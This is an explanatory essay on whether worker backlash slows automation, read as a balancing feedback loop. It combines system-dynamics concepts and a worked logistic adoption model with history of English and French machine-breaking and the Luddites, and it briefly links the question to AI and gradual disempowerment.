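# Backlash against automation as a balancing feedback: machine-breaking, the China trade shock, the Hollywood strikes and AI

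## What a balancing feedback is, and how to tell whether backlash slowed anything

Backlash against automation is organised or mass reaction by people who are losing paid work to machines or expect to lose it. It can be a riot, a strike, a vote, a law or a refusal to use the new equipment. English textile workers smashed machinery in the 1810s, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830, and Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Imports can set off a similar reaction when they replace what local workers make, as Chinese manufactured goods did in the United States from the 1990s on. Displacement is the loss of paid work to a machine, an AI system or an import.

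In theory, backlash slows displacement. As machines replace workers, people grow angry and make trouble for the firms that install the machines, and those firms then install fewer. Systems analysts call this a balancing feedback, meaning a loop in which a change sets off a reaction that works against that change. It is hard to tell whether backlash has slowed displacement in practice, because displacement can continue after a backlash and still be slower than it would have been, and nobody can observe how fast it would have gone otherwise.

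Whether backlash slows automation matters for AI because a dependable backlash would limit how fast AI systems replace people, without anyone having to design a safeguard. If its effect is weak or comes too late, there is more reason to worry about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them in each.

### How a causal loop works

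The vocabulary comes from system dynamics, a way of modelling companies, cities and economies as networks of causes. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, draws these networks as arrows between quantities and gives each arrow a sign. A plus sign means that a rise in the cause lifts the effect above the level it would otherwise have had, and a fall drops it below that level. A minus sign means the opposite, so a rise in the cause pushes the effect below that level. Protest can therefore have a negative effect on the number of machines even if the number goes up every year, as long as it goes up by less than it would have without the protest.

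A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point forms a loop. Each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel. If the loop has an even number of minus signs, the change returns in its original direction and enlarges itself, so the loop is reinforcing. Sterman's example is the Cold War arms race, in which more NATO weapons led to more Soviet weapons, which led to more NATO weapons. If the number is odd, the change returns in the opposite direction and counteracts the original change, so the loop is balancing. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, Sterman calls counting the minus signs "the fast way" but prefers to trace a small change around the whole loop, because it is easy to give an arrow the wrong sign.

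The backlash loop, written out, looks like this:

displacement →(+) grievance →(+) organised action →(+) cost of adopting the machine →(−) adoption →(+) displacement

Suppose a hundred more people than usual lose their work in a year. More people are aggrieved, more of them join a strike or a riot, and owning the machine becomes more expensive or more dangerous. Fewer firms then buy the machine, so fewer people lose their jobs. A legal ban is the extreme case, because no law-abiding firm can buy the machine at any price. The loop is balancing because it has one negative link, in which greater expense or danger reduces purchases.

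### Where the loop can break

Every arrow in that chain is a hypothesis about cause and effect, and any of them can fail.

People who lose work may find other jobs, retire, or blame something other than the machine, and then displacement produces little grievance against the machine. Grievance may also fail to become action, because people who lose their trade tend to lose their bargaining power too. Lund University's *May Day* finds that in early 1900s Sweden, areas that got electricity early had more strikes, but the strikers came from occupations whose bargaining power the technology had strengthened, not from those it threatened. The threatened workers mostly stayed quiet, so someone who saw only the strike count would wrongly conclude that displacement had led to backlash.

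Organised action can succeed politically and still impose no cost. From the 1490s to the 1640s the English Crown tried to stop landlords from enclosing arable land for sheep pasture, which threw farming families off it. In *Habitation versus Improvement*, a chapter of *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi describes how landlords got round the laws. They had their own servants sworn onto the juries, and ploughing a single furrow across a field was sometimes enough to escape the penalty.

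Organised action makes machines more expensive to own, but strikes also make people more expensive to employ, so a firm facing a strike may want the machine more than before. In the 1820s British mill owners facing a spinners' strike hired the inventor Richard Roberts to develop a self-acting spinning machine, which he patented in 1825. When an arrow seems to need both a plus and a minus sign, Sterman advises drawing two arrows, because there is usually more than one causal path. Here the second path runs from organised action to the cost of labour, then to adoption and displacement, with plus signs throughout. This forms a reinforcing loop, in which backlash brings the machine sooner. Which path has the stronger effect in a given industry is an empirical question.

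Finally, a town can keep a machine out and still lose the jobs if a rival town installs it and sells the same goods for less. Resistance has then reduced adoption in one place without reducing displacement.

### Strength and delay

Even an unbroken loop may reduce displacement very little. Its strength is how much displacement falls for a given amount of backlash. The systems analyst Donella Meadows argues that this strength is meaningful only relative to the force the loop has to correct. In one of her examples, a thermostat keeps a house warm on a cold day but fails if someone opens all the windows. In another, traditional limits on fishing were adequate until boats had radar and drift nets. By the same reasoning, a strike that could hold off a machine saving its owner 5% of costs may achieve nothing against a machine that saves 60%.

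The delay is the time between the start of displacement and the moment the reaction changes it. Meadows's book *Thinking in Systems* divides delay into three parts, using the example of a car dealer who is trying to keep the right number of cars on the lot. The dealer takes some days to be sure that a change in sales is real (a perception delay) and a few more to adjust the orders fully (a response delay), and then the factory needs time to send the cars (a delivery delay). Backlash has the same three delays, because workers need time to see that a bad year is part of a trend, then to organise, and a parliament or a court needs time to act. The dealer's delays make the stock of cars swing above and below the target. Lost trades recover less easily than a car lot, since skills fade and people move away, so the main danger of a long delay in backlash is that most of the jobs have gone by the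 time the reaction arrives. Like strength, delay matters as a ratio, in this case to the time the machine takes to spread. A ten-year delay is tolerable if the machine takes sixty years to spread, but if it takes eight, the reaction comes too late.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Accounts of backlash often call it a success or a failure without saying which outcome they mean. Firms may give up the machine for good. They may postpone it, so that the same jobs disappear some years later. They may go ahead on better terms for the workers, such as higher pay for those who run the machine or a promise of no forced redundancies. Or the jobs may disappear on schedule, with the state or the employer supporting those who lose them through pensions, retraining or poor relief.

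Abandoning or postponing a machine reduces displacement, at least for a time. A clause that makes the machine more expensive to use will slow its adoption somewhat, but an agreement on better terms can also remove the last obstacle to adoption. *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997), a study of how technologies spread, lists opposition among the factors that set the pace. It adds that opposition can push developers to answer society's objections, after which the improved technology spreads further.

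Compensation addresses the grievance without reducing displacement. It may be well worth having, but it can weaken the loop that protects jobs, because people who have received a decent payment have less reason to strike. Sterman observes that every balancing loop has a goal. If the protesters' goal is income, a payment ends the protest while automation continues, but it doesn't satisfy protesters who want the work itself.

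### What a postponement is worth

Postponement is the outcome observers most readily dismiss as failure, so it helps to measure it. The natural unit is the job-year, which is one job kept for one year.

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few buyers are left. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in 1838 for populations with limited resources. As *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) explains, it treats adoption as a kind of contagion between those who have the new thing and those who might still get it. If *b* is the growth rate and *t*ₘ the midpoint, the share of adoption completed at time *t* is

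1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*ₘ)))

Under the formula, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same percentage every year. That ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so it must grow by a factor of 81, which takes ln(81)/*b* years. If *b* is 0.3 a year, that is 4.39/0.3, or about 14.6 years, which is fast but not unusual. Grubler estimates that going from 10% to 90% took 12 years for the replacement of horses by cars on American roads and 31 years for the building of the American canal network. He found that durations of 15 to 30 years were the most common in two large samples of technical and social changes.

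A hypothetical industry has 1,000 jobs that a machine can do, and they disappear along this curve. When 100 have gone, protest halts adoption for ten years. Adoption then resumes where it left off, at the old rate. Each of the remaining 900 jobs disappears ten years later than it would have, so the halt preserves 900 × 10 = 9,000 job-years. All 1,000 jobs are gone in the end, as they would have been without the protest.

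Most of that benefit comes after the halt ends. Without the halt, about 690 jobs would have gone by the end of the ten years, but many of them would have lasted for part of the decade anyway, so only about 2,600 of the 9,000 job-years fall within the halt. The rest come later, because the remaining jobs last longer than they would have without it. A historian who stopped counting when the machines came back would miss more than two thirds of the effect.

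The result depends heavily on what happens next, and on when the protest comes. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Reaction | Years from 10% to 90% of jobs lost | Job-years saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.6 | 0 |
| Ten-year halt at 10%, then the old rate | 24.6 | 9,000 |
| Ten-year halt at 10%, then twice the old rate | 17.3 | about 5,200 |
| Ten-year halt at 10%, then all 900 jobs go at once | 10 | about 1,300 |
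| Ten-year halt at 50%, then the old rate | 24.6 | 5,000 |
| Rate halved from 10% onwards | 29.3 | about 7,700 |

The catch-up cases reflect the tendency of machines to get better and cheaper while people are keeping them out. If firms are ready to install them the moment the halt ends, most of the gain disappears. Starting the same halt 7.3 years later, at 50%, saves 4,000 fewer job-years. Halving the rate doubles the 14.6 years to 29.3, but saves fewer job-years than a ten-year halt at the start without catch-up.

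Real adoption is never this smooth, and some technologies fit lopsided curves better. Job-years also leave out, among other things, what buyers lose by waiting for cheaper goods. They also ignore age, which is what matters to a worker. Ten more years in a job would take a 55-year-old to retirement but leave a 20-year-old, by then 30, in a trade that is about to disappear.

### The counterfactual problem

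Each of these figures is the difference between what happened with the protest and what would have happened without it. Investigators have to estimate the latter, called the counterfactual, and several things can make a protest that had no effect look effective.

One is a machine that was barely profitable anyway. If it saves its owner only a few pounds a year over hand labour, a small fall in wages is enough to make it not worth running. An owner who was already about to put it away may do so the week after a riot, and people then credit the riot. But a thin margin also makes real deterrence easier, since a small extra risk can change the owner's decision. Backlash is therefore most likely to work against marginal machines, where its effect is also hardest to prove.

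The S-curve itself is another. Sterman's model of adoption already contains a balancing loop, saturation, because fewer potential adopters remain as adoption proceeds. In the example above, job losses peak at 75 a year at the midpoint and fall to 27 a year by the 90% mark without any protest. If people protest most when losses are heaviest, a slowdown will follow the protest whether or not the protest had any effect.

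A trade slump can cause both unrest and a fall in orders for machines, so the two can occur together without either causing the other. A district that drives machines out may only move them to the next district, which reduces the number of machines locally but not nationally.

Polanyi accused a generation of historians of the opposite error, which was to conclude that the laws against enclosure had been futile because enclosure won in the end. He replied that slowing a change can be the whole point of resisting it, because the pace decides whether the people it uproots have time to find another living. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), a commentary on Polanyi's work, notes that scholars of international political economy have seldom taken up this idea. Polanyi is right that a delay can be valuable, as the 9,000 job-years illustrate, but his historical case that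 the laws caused one is much weaker. He credits the Tudors and early Stuarts with slowing enclosure until society could bear it, but he gives no estimate of how fast it would have gone without them, and he concedes that the laws never seem to have obstructed it seriously.

Researchers usually get closer to an answer by comparing places that were alike except for an accident. *More Power to the People*, the research behind the Swedish finding about strikes, does this with the electricity grid. The line connecting two large hydroelectric plants fixed the grid's layout without regard to conditions along the way, so places that happened to lie near it can fairly be compared with places that did not. This comparison can show how a new technology affected protest, which is the first half of the loop. Testing the second half, how protest affected the technology's spread, requires a different accident,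 one that brought unrest to some places but not to others with the same machines, wages and reasons to buy.

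## Machine-breaking before the Luddites, in the West of England and in France

Eighteenth-century cloth-making comes close to such an accident. The same few machines reached Lancashire, Yorkshire and the West of England (here Gloucestershire, Somerset and Wiltshire), and workers fought them hard in some districts and barely at all in others. The comparison is imperfect because the districts organised their work differently, which is partly why resistance varied.

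Making woollen cloth meant untangling the fleece (scribbling), spinning it, weaving it, and then dressing the cloth by raising a soft surface, the nap, and cutting it level. Five machines took over parts of that work:

| Machine | What it did | Whose work it replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spinning jenny | Spun many threads at once, at first by hand power | Women spinning one thread at a time on a wheel at home |
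| Scribbling engine | Drew the fleece between toothed rollers to separate the fibres | Men who scribbled by hand |
| Fly-shuttle | Shot the thread across a wide loom when the weaver pulled a cord | The second weaver at a broad loom |
| Gig mill | Turned a drum set with teasels (prickly seed heads) against the cloth to raise the nap | Shearmen, who raised it by hand |
| Shearing frame | Drove heavy shears across the cloth by power to cut the nap | Shearmen, who cut it by hand |

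### Riot as a way of bargaining

Workers often smashed machines they had no objection to, in order to put pressure on their employers. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this "collective bargaining by riot". At Melksham in Wiltshire in 1738, weavers cut the warps in a clothier's looms because he had lowered their pay. Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise.

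Wrecking suited these trades because weavers worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, which made an ordinary strike hard to sustain. Strikebreakers could not work on a broken loom, and a small employer could survive a few idle weeks more easily than the loss of his equipment. Hobsbawm judged the method at least as effective as any other available to weavers, seamen and miners before national unions. These successes don't count as cases of delayed displacement, because the workers were fighting over wages and conditions.

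Hostility to labour-saving machines was a separate matter, and Hobsbawm thought it surprisingly weak in practice. Firms tended to install machines in good years, when work was plentiful and few people felt threatened. By the time a slump came, firms had workers trained to run the machines, and the old workers could do little but smash things at random. The perception delay was often long enough to make the reaction useless.

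### The jenny in Lancashire and Somerset

James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in 1764, and the first version spun eight threads at once, according to the Tolpuddle Martyrs website. In late 1768 and early 1769, crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned jennies and pulled down houses that contained them. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes this resistance as "muscular but short-lived". The cotton industry was growing so fast that the people displaced by the jennies soon found work in it.

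Larger, powered jennies brought a more bitter fight in the late 1770s. A crowd attacked Richard Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, lost two men to gunfire and one to drowning, then came back and destroyed it. The rioters of those years broke jennies with more than 24 spindles, which only a factory could use, and spared the smaller ones. Griffin writes that the riots delayed the large machines, though for less time than in Somerset, but gives no figure for the delay.

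In Somerset the delay in adopting spinning jennies lasted about ten years. When clothiers, the merchants who organised the trade, first tried jennies at Shepton Mallet in 1776, a riot followed, and men came from Wiltshire to join it. British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550*, a history of the Wiltshire trades, reports that the leading clothiers of the three counties then met at Bristol and announced that they would go ahead. Advertisements for jennies ran in the Salisbury newspaper for a while and then stopped. More protest followed in 1781, and the machines came into wide use only in the late 1780s.

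That was also when the cloth trade picked up, so poor trade might explain the wait as well as the riots do. But the American war seems to have hurt Yorkshire's trade more than Wiltshire's, and Yorkshire's woollen industry was already using jennies by 1776, which counts against that explanation. Yorkshire also had less reason to resist. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes weavers there keeping one or two jennies in their cottages for their families to work, so the household that lost the hand-spinning got the machine. The riots probably caused much of Somerset's delay, but a system in which clothiers gained at the spinners' expense also contributed.

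Once jennies spread through Wiltshire, nobody rioted. British History Online suggests that the spinners, mostly women scattered across the countryside, had no effective way to press their objections. The complaints came from landlords and parish officers, who saw the cost of poor relief rising. In 1793 they offered the clothiers a subsidy to keep sending spinning out to the villages.

### Scribblers and weavers

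The scribbling engine met little lasting opposition in Yorkshire, where journeymen in small workshops did scribbling along with several other jobs. In the West of England, wealthy clothiers employed men who did only scribbling, so the engine threatened these workers' whole living. When Joseph Phelps, a clothier at Bradford-on-Avon, installed one in 1791, a crowd burned it.

Griffin says that later attempts elsewhere in Wiltshire and Somerset met equally vigorous resistance, while British History Online finds no further opposition and notes that the engines were long established fifteen years later. Either way, the engines were delayed by well under fifteen years. The jennies were now producing so much yarn that weavers were in demand, and a displaced scribbler could take up weaving.

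The fly-shuttle was kept out for longer. Yorkshire weavers began using it soon after 1760. An attempt to introduce it at Trowbridge in 1792 caused enough trouble to bring in the dragoons, and in 1803 most Wiltshire weavers had still never seen one. It probably became common there in the last years of the Napoleonic Wars, when weavers were scarce. Wiltshire was therefore roughly fifty years behind Yorkshire, but resistance can explain only the part of that delay that came after clothiers began trying to introduce the shuttle, perhaps twenty years. People were fighting the loss of the second weaver's job on two-person looms. Weavers seem to have objected less around Trowbridge, where many made narrow cloth on one-person looms and the shuttle saved time without removing anyone.

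### The Wiltshire Outrages

Shearmen had more bargaining power than spinners, scribblers or weavers. They controlled entry to their craft, and in 1803 they earned about 12 shillings a week, against 7½ to 10 for a broadloom weaver. Workers threatened by electricity in early twentieth-century Sweden mostly did not protest, but the shearmen still had their bargaining power when the machines arrived.

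They also had a legal argument, because a Tudor statute banned gig mills, though it was unclear whether the ban covered the new machines. In 1767 about 500 of them marched on a gig mill that the clothier William Everett had built at Horningsham, and a crowd destroyed it. Gloucestershire clothiers began using the gig mill on fine cloth in the 1790s without interference from their men. They got a better finish and took trade from Wiltshire.

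Two Warminster clothiers followed their example in April 1802. Their workers walked out, and the strike spread to other towns. Over the following months shearmen attacked the property of clothiers they disliked, felling trees, ruining cloth and setting fire to barns, hayricks and dog kennels. In July, according to KA Canal Times' *Thomas Helliker*, an armed group broke into an isolated mill at Littleton. Farm workers refused to help put out the fires. An organised union was behind the violence, and Griffin uses it to correct Hobsbawm's assumption that organised unions hardly existed yet in trades that wrecked machines.

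The strike at Staverton backfired. John Jones, who owned a new six-storey factory there, responded by asking for soldiers and installing shearing frames. This is the reinforcing path described earlier, in which trouble with workers gives an employer another reason to mechanise. Attackers came to the mill, but armed guards limited the damage to broken windows.

Elsewhere the campaign bought time. How much is uncertain:

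- Griffin says that gig mills and shearing frames did not come into use for "several years", except in the factories of the most determined innovators.
- Hobsbawm says that the shearmen "certainly postponed" mechanisation, and cites a petition of 1816 complaining that Trowbridge had no gigs or frames in wartime but was now getting more every day.
- Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, says that the gig mill did not return until after 1815, a delay of about thirteen years.

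Horn's version slightly overstates the case. One Trowbridge firm, J. & T. Clark, had a gig mill in 1804, although it stopped dressing its own cloth in 1808, possibly because of renewed violence. Shearing frames did spread rapidly in Trowbridge after 1816, so thirteen years is about right for the town and probably too long for mills in the country.

The shearmen may not deserve all the credit. Small clothiers disliked a machine that favoured their richer rivals, and magistrates were slow to help its owners. Hobsbawm concedes that nobody can separate the workers' effect from that of reluctant employers. The law gave the shearmen no lasting help, and Parliament repealed the old restrictions in 1809. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a parliamentary committee had looked mainly at whether machine-dressed cloth was as good as hand-dressed cloth. Once satisfied that it was, the members had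 little interest in protecting the men.

The delay helped older shearmen most, because they could finish their working lives in the trade. Its drawback for younger shearmen was that they lost their jobs in a slump instead of a boom. A shearman who lost his job in 1805 could have tried weaving, as the scribblers had, but after 1815 the weavers themselves were almost continuously short of work.

### Did resistance hand the trade to Yorkshire?

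A district that kept a machine out could lose work, as the trade that went to Gloucestershire's gig mills shows. Resistance has also been blamed for ruining the whole West of England industry, which dominated English woollens in 1700 but was little more than a backwater by 1850, when the West Riding of Yorkshire was supreme. Randall (1989), in *Work, culture and resistance to machinery in the West of England*, accepts that differences in products and marketing mattered a good deal, but argues that resistance mattered too. Every innovation met major opposition in the West, whereas opposition was an obstacle only once in the West Riding, when it came from the croppers, as shearmen were called in Yorkshire.

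One reply is that Yorkshire's rise started too early for the West's resistance to explain it. Sugden, Keibek and colleagues (2023), in *Adam Smith revisited*, traced where male cloth workers lived and found about 40% of them in the West Riding by the middle of the eighteenth century, before the jenny existed. They attributed this to running water, cheap coal and a low cost of living. Cheap coal mattered long before steam engines because it heated the dye vats and lowered the wage a family needed to live on. This addresses the origin of Yorkshire's lead but not its later growth. The West Riding's share reached 75% by 1817, and most of the West's resistance took place during the decades of that growth.

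Wiltshire's own history is stronger evidence against the charge that a shortage of machines ruined the county. The trade flourished through most of the war, when fly-shuttles and dressing machines were rare, and declined after 1815, as they spread. The Clarks started in 1801 with £500 borrowed from an uncle and had £10,929 by the end of 1815. Trowbridge, where the shearing frame arrived late, held up best after the war. In 1838 it had 19 mills, against four at Bradford-on-Avon.

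War may have hidden some of the damage by keeping French competitors out of the market. Even so, British History Online gives more weight to the West's concentration on fine cloth, for which demand could not grow much, and to competition from worsteds, a smoother cloth made from combed long wool. It concludes that backward machinery does not appear to explain the decline. Foreign tariffs also reduced exports. Resistance probably did slow the West down, as Randall argues, but it looks like a minor cause of the collapse.

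### France in 1789

Horn thinks machine-breaking had a far greater effect in France, where it had been less common than in England until the eve of the Revolution. On 14 July 1789, while Parisians stormed the Bastille, 200 to 300 woollen workers pushed past the soldiers guarding the Seine bridges at Rouen and destroyed English-style textile machines in the workshops on the other side. By the end of autumn, crowds in and around the city had wrecked more than 700 spinning jennies.

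The clearest case of deterrence is Troyes, in Champagne, where rioters murdered the mayor in September 1789. Hunger was the main grievance, but placards had also accused him of favouring machines. The next day the town's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though this would put at least 800 people out of work. Several leading firms dropped plans to buy Arkwright's machines, and in 1791 hundreds of women spinners stopped another attempt to bring in jennies. Substantial investment in machinery resumed only under the Consulate, Napoleon's first government, which took power in 1799.

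At Saint-Étienne the metalworker Jacques Sauvade built a water-powered workshop for stamping out forks and other metal goods. When fork-makers gathered outside, he promised to hold off and handed two essential rollers to the mayor. The crowd returned the next day and burned the workshop. Sauvade eventually moved to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where the workers accepted his methods. Fork-making flourished there and died out around Saint-Étienne.

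Horn argues from cases like these that most French textile firms postponed mechanisation for roughly ten years, until the Consulate. He thinks the state was the deciding factor. English manufacturers could count on troops and courts, while French manufacturers in the 1790s had seen crowds bring down a government and could not be sure that anyone would protect them. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, a shorter essay by Horn, concludes that the French crowds "largely got what they wanted", while the English ones only hastened what they were trying to stop.

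This contrast is overstated. Much of the English repression Horn describes, including 155 new barracks in industrial districts, dates from 1792 or later, so it cannot explain why English firms kept mechanising through the riots of the 1770s. The French state also acted against machine-breaking. Rouen's militia killed five rioters in July 1789, the authorities hanged six more for the riot of 3 and 4 August, and a decree of 1791 compensated owners for broken machines. Charles Ballot, an earlier historian of French mechanisation, reviewed this response and concluded that workers' hostility had not been a serious obstacle. Frank Manuel, who studied French machine-breaking in the 1930s, agreed.

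A more fundamental objection is economic. Allen (2009), in *Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that the jenny was profitable in Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of equipment, but not in France. If so, French firms had little reason to buy jennies even in peaceful times, and the riots ended the use of a machine that was already marginal. Horn could reply that French workshops were installing English-style machines at record rates just before the Revolution. But public money paid for some of them, so the purchases are weak evidence that the machines were profitable. Allen's premise about British wages is also open to doubt, because hand spinners earned very little in Britain too.

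Horn's own explanation of why the riots ended adds to the difficulty. The shorter essay lists a general lack of economic opportunities to introduce new machines among the reasons machine-breaking almost disappeared after 1791. Firms that could not have bought machines profitably in the 1790s would have held off even without the threat of riots, and France was at war from 1792.

The best direct evidence of fear comes from the manufacturers of Troyes, who told the National Assembly in 1791 that they had stopped investing in machines because rioters attacked them so often. The manufacturers were asking for money at the time, which gave them a reason to blame the crowd. But they also moved into linen and high-quality hand-woven cottons, which needed no new spinning machines, and that fits their explanation. Horn's case is therefore good for Troyes. The ten years are an upper limit on the rioters'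 effect across France as a whole, because war and poor returns would have held back many of the same machines anyway.

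## The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire, mostly between March 1811 and the end of April 1812. They signed their threatening letters with the name Ned Ludd. According to legend, Ludd was a Midlands apprentice who was told by his master to "square" (adjust) the needles of his knitting machine and flattened them with a hammer.

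The Luddites of the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire shared a name but had different aims. Midlands knitters wanted better pay and an end to shoddy goods, and they broke machines of a kind they had long worked on themselves. Yorkshire croppers wanted to stop the shearing frame from ending their trade. Lancashire weavers wanted to get rid of the power loom, at a time when crowds in the same towns were also rioting over food and politics.

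Randall (2006) explains in *Engines of Mischief* that all three regions were in a deep slump. Britain was blockading ports under French control, and in 1809 the United States retaliated by closing its ports to British ships. Yorkshire woollens and Lancashire cottons lost a large market. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so food became expensive just as work ran short. The slump makes it hard to isolate the effects of the attacks.

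### The Midlands knitters

English knitters had used the stocking frame, a hand-worked knitting machine, for two centuries. Most of them rented their frames and owed the rent even in weeks when they had no work. As demand fell, the hosiers, the merchants who supplied the work and sold the stockings, cut piece rates. Some also had flat cloth knitted on wide frames, then cut it into stocking shapes and sewed up the back. These "cut-ups" took less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and to "colts", workers who had not served an apprenticeship. The knitters had accepted wide frames for making pantaloons, but they objected to the cheap stockings, which they thought would ruin the trade's reputation and their pay.

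In February 1811, Griffin says, knitters started by taking the jack-wires out of frames in the village of Arnold, which stopped the frames without damaging them. They left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March, after a protest in Nottingham, a crowd went to Arnold and broke 50 or 60 frames. More attacks followed, and on 26 March a meeting of hosiers recommended that the trade pay the old prices for stockings knitted to shape.

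The summer was quiet. In the autumn trade worsened, hosiers made more cut-ups, and the attacks resumed on a larger scale. On 10 November a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. Gunfire killed one of the attackers, but the rest regrouped, forced their way in and smashed the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone.

*Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* (Roberts, 2017) counts 151 Luddite incidents up to February 1812, 124 of them in Nottinghamshire. By then the knitters had broken about 1,000 frames, and The Victorian Web puts the cost at £6,000 to £10,000. Most attacks took place in villages, where houses were scattered and woods were close. At Blidworth and Beeston the attackers posted guards on the roads so that nobody could fetch soldiers.

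### The Yorkshire croppers

In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machine itself. A parliamentary committee noted in 1806 that employers who adopted shearing frames could do without some of their men, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, there was no hope that the woollen trade would have grown enough to make up for the lost jobs. William Horsfall put frames into his mill at Marsden, near Huddersfield, in 1807. Other owners began to follow only in 1809, the year Parliament repealed the old restrictions on cloth-dressing machines. Randall thinks fear of retaliation partly explains the delay.

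The slump then sped up adoption. Small master dressers, who ran finishing workshops, could no longer match the prices of firms with machines, so they reluctantly bought frames too. The frames therefore multiplied during the slump, when they hurt the croppers most. This differs from Hobsbawm's usual pattern, in which firms mechanise in good years and workers react in bad ones.

On 22 February 1812 about a hundred Luddites with blackened faces smashed frames in two sets of workshops outside Huddersfield. Their leader then called a roll, each man answered with a number, and they marched away. By late March the raids had reached the Leeds district. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* reports that magistrates advised owners to take their machines down before the Luddites came. James Brook of Honley had already dismantled his recently bought frame,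 but the Luddites smashed it anyway and left his hand shears undamaged. By early April, six weeks after the first raid, most of the small masters who had bought frames had either taken them down or lost them.

The large mills were still working. On 9 April about 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, near Wakefield, doing about £700 of damage. Two nights later they attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright was expecting them. He had built a breastwork of flagstones at the windows to fire from, and soldiers spent every night inside. The attackers struck the doors with sledgehammers and then axes while the defenders shot at them, but withdrew before getting in. They left behind two badly wounded men, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, neither of them a cropper, and both died.

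Rawfolds exposed a weakness in the campaign. The croppers could frighten a small master into giving up his frame, but the fortified mills would go on finishing cloth more cheaply and take his customers. He would then have to bring the frame back or close. A town that rejects a machine faces the same problem when a rival town installs it, but here the rival was only a few miles away.

Some croppers decided to kill the mill owners. On 18 April someone shot at Cartwright and missed. On 28 April George Mellor and several others shot Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and he died of the wound. After that, raids for weapons largely replaced attacks on machines.

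### The Lancashire and Cheshire weavers

Edmund Cartwright had invented a power loom, driven by an engine or a water wheel, in about 1787. A Manchester factory that tried a revised version burned down in 1791, in suspicious circumstances. The twenty years of delay that followed were at least partly due to the early looms themselves, which did not work well. Randall says that only by 1811 had improvements made a power loom for coarse calico economically viable.

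Weavers tried to negotiate limits on the looms and failed. On the night of 20 March 1812, men broke the windows of William Radcliffe's factory in Stockport and threw in lighted torches, which went out. In April the attacks merged with other unrest. A crowd wrecked the Manchester Exchange over national politics. On 14 April a crowd of more than 3,000 destroyed the looms at Goodair's factory at Edgley, near Stockport. Two men in women's clothes, calling themselves General Ludd's wives, led parties around the district demanding food and money. Five days of food riots began in Manchester the next day.

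The worst fighting was at Middleton, where Daniel Burton and Sons had a power-loom mill. On 20 April a crowd attacked the mill, and its defenders fatally wounded five of them. The crowd came back the next day with armed miners, failed again to take the mill, and destroyed Burton's house instead. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, that held about 170 steam looms, a loss of more than £6,000.

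Some days after the fight at Middleton, Burton's firm announced that it would stop working its looms. People said its insurers would not cover the losses. This is the clearest case in the episode of the backlash loop working as expected in theory.

### Troops, rewards and the gallows

The government thought it was facing something close to an insurrection. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, and said that no local disturbance had ever needed so large a force. By May 1812 General Maitland had about 7,000 men in and around Manchester, and other generals had 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Randall cites one estimate of 35,000 men in all, including the militia.

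Using soldiers to guard mills affected the economics of machinery as well as public order. When the public pays for the guards, the owner avoids much of the extra cost that rioters are trying to impose, so protest does less to raise the price of using a machine.

Rewards achieved much less. Nottingham's corporation and leading hosiers set up a secret committee with about £2,000 to offer, and manufacturers around Huddersfield offered 500 guineas. A poster reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* offers a £200 reward over a raid on a knitter's house at Lenton by masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs. Hardly any neighbours came forward, partly from sympathy and partly from fear, until magistrates turned to mass arrests, spies and brutal interrogation.

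In February 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation, meaning exile to a penal colony. Lord Byron attacked the bill in the House of Lords, but it became law by early March. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk and an opponent of the Luddites, had warned that it would backfire because his informants refused to give evidence that might hang someone. Randall agrees that the act was useless to prosecutors, but thinks the threat of hanging, together with the extra troops, changed the atmosphere in the Midlands. The Nottingham trials that March dealt with offences committed before the act, so the court had to use the old law and transported five men.

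The new Act covered only machines used in framework knitting, so prosecutors in the north relied on other charges. Four people were hanged at Lancaster for the Westhoughton fire, but juries there acquitted dozens of accused Luddites, and the Crown pardoned those who took an oath of loyalty. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, dates the decline of Lancashire Luddism to these acquittals and pardons. Luddism in Yorkshire ended more harshly, with 17 men hanged in January 1813 after trials before a special court at York. Mellor and two others were hanged for Horsfall's murder, and the rest for crimes such as robbery and the attack on Rawfolds.

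### What the knitters won

The Midlands attacks raised pay. The old prices of March 1811 held until the autumn, about seven months. Roberts believes this was the main reason the frame-breaking stopped for the summer, though two London magistrates sent to Nottingham also pointed out that short nights gave the knitters less opportunity. Derbyshire is a useful check on the second explanation because frame-breaking spread there in late autumn, when the nights were long. The Derby hosiers made concessions just over a week later, and the trouble stayed mostly in villages near the Nottinghamshire border.

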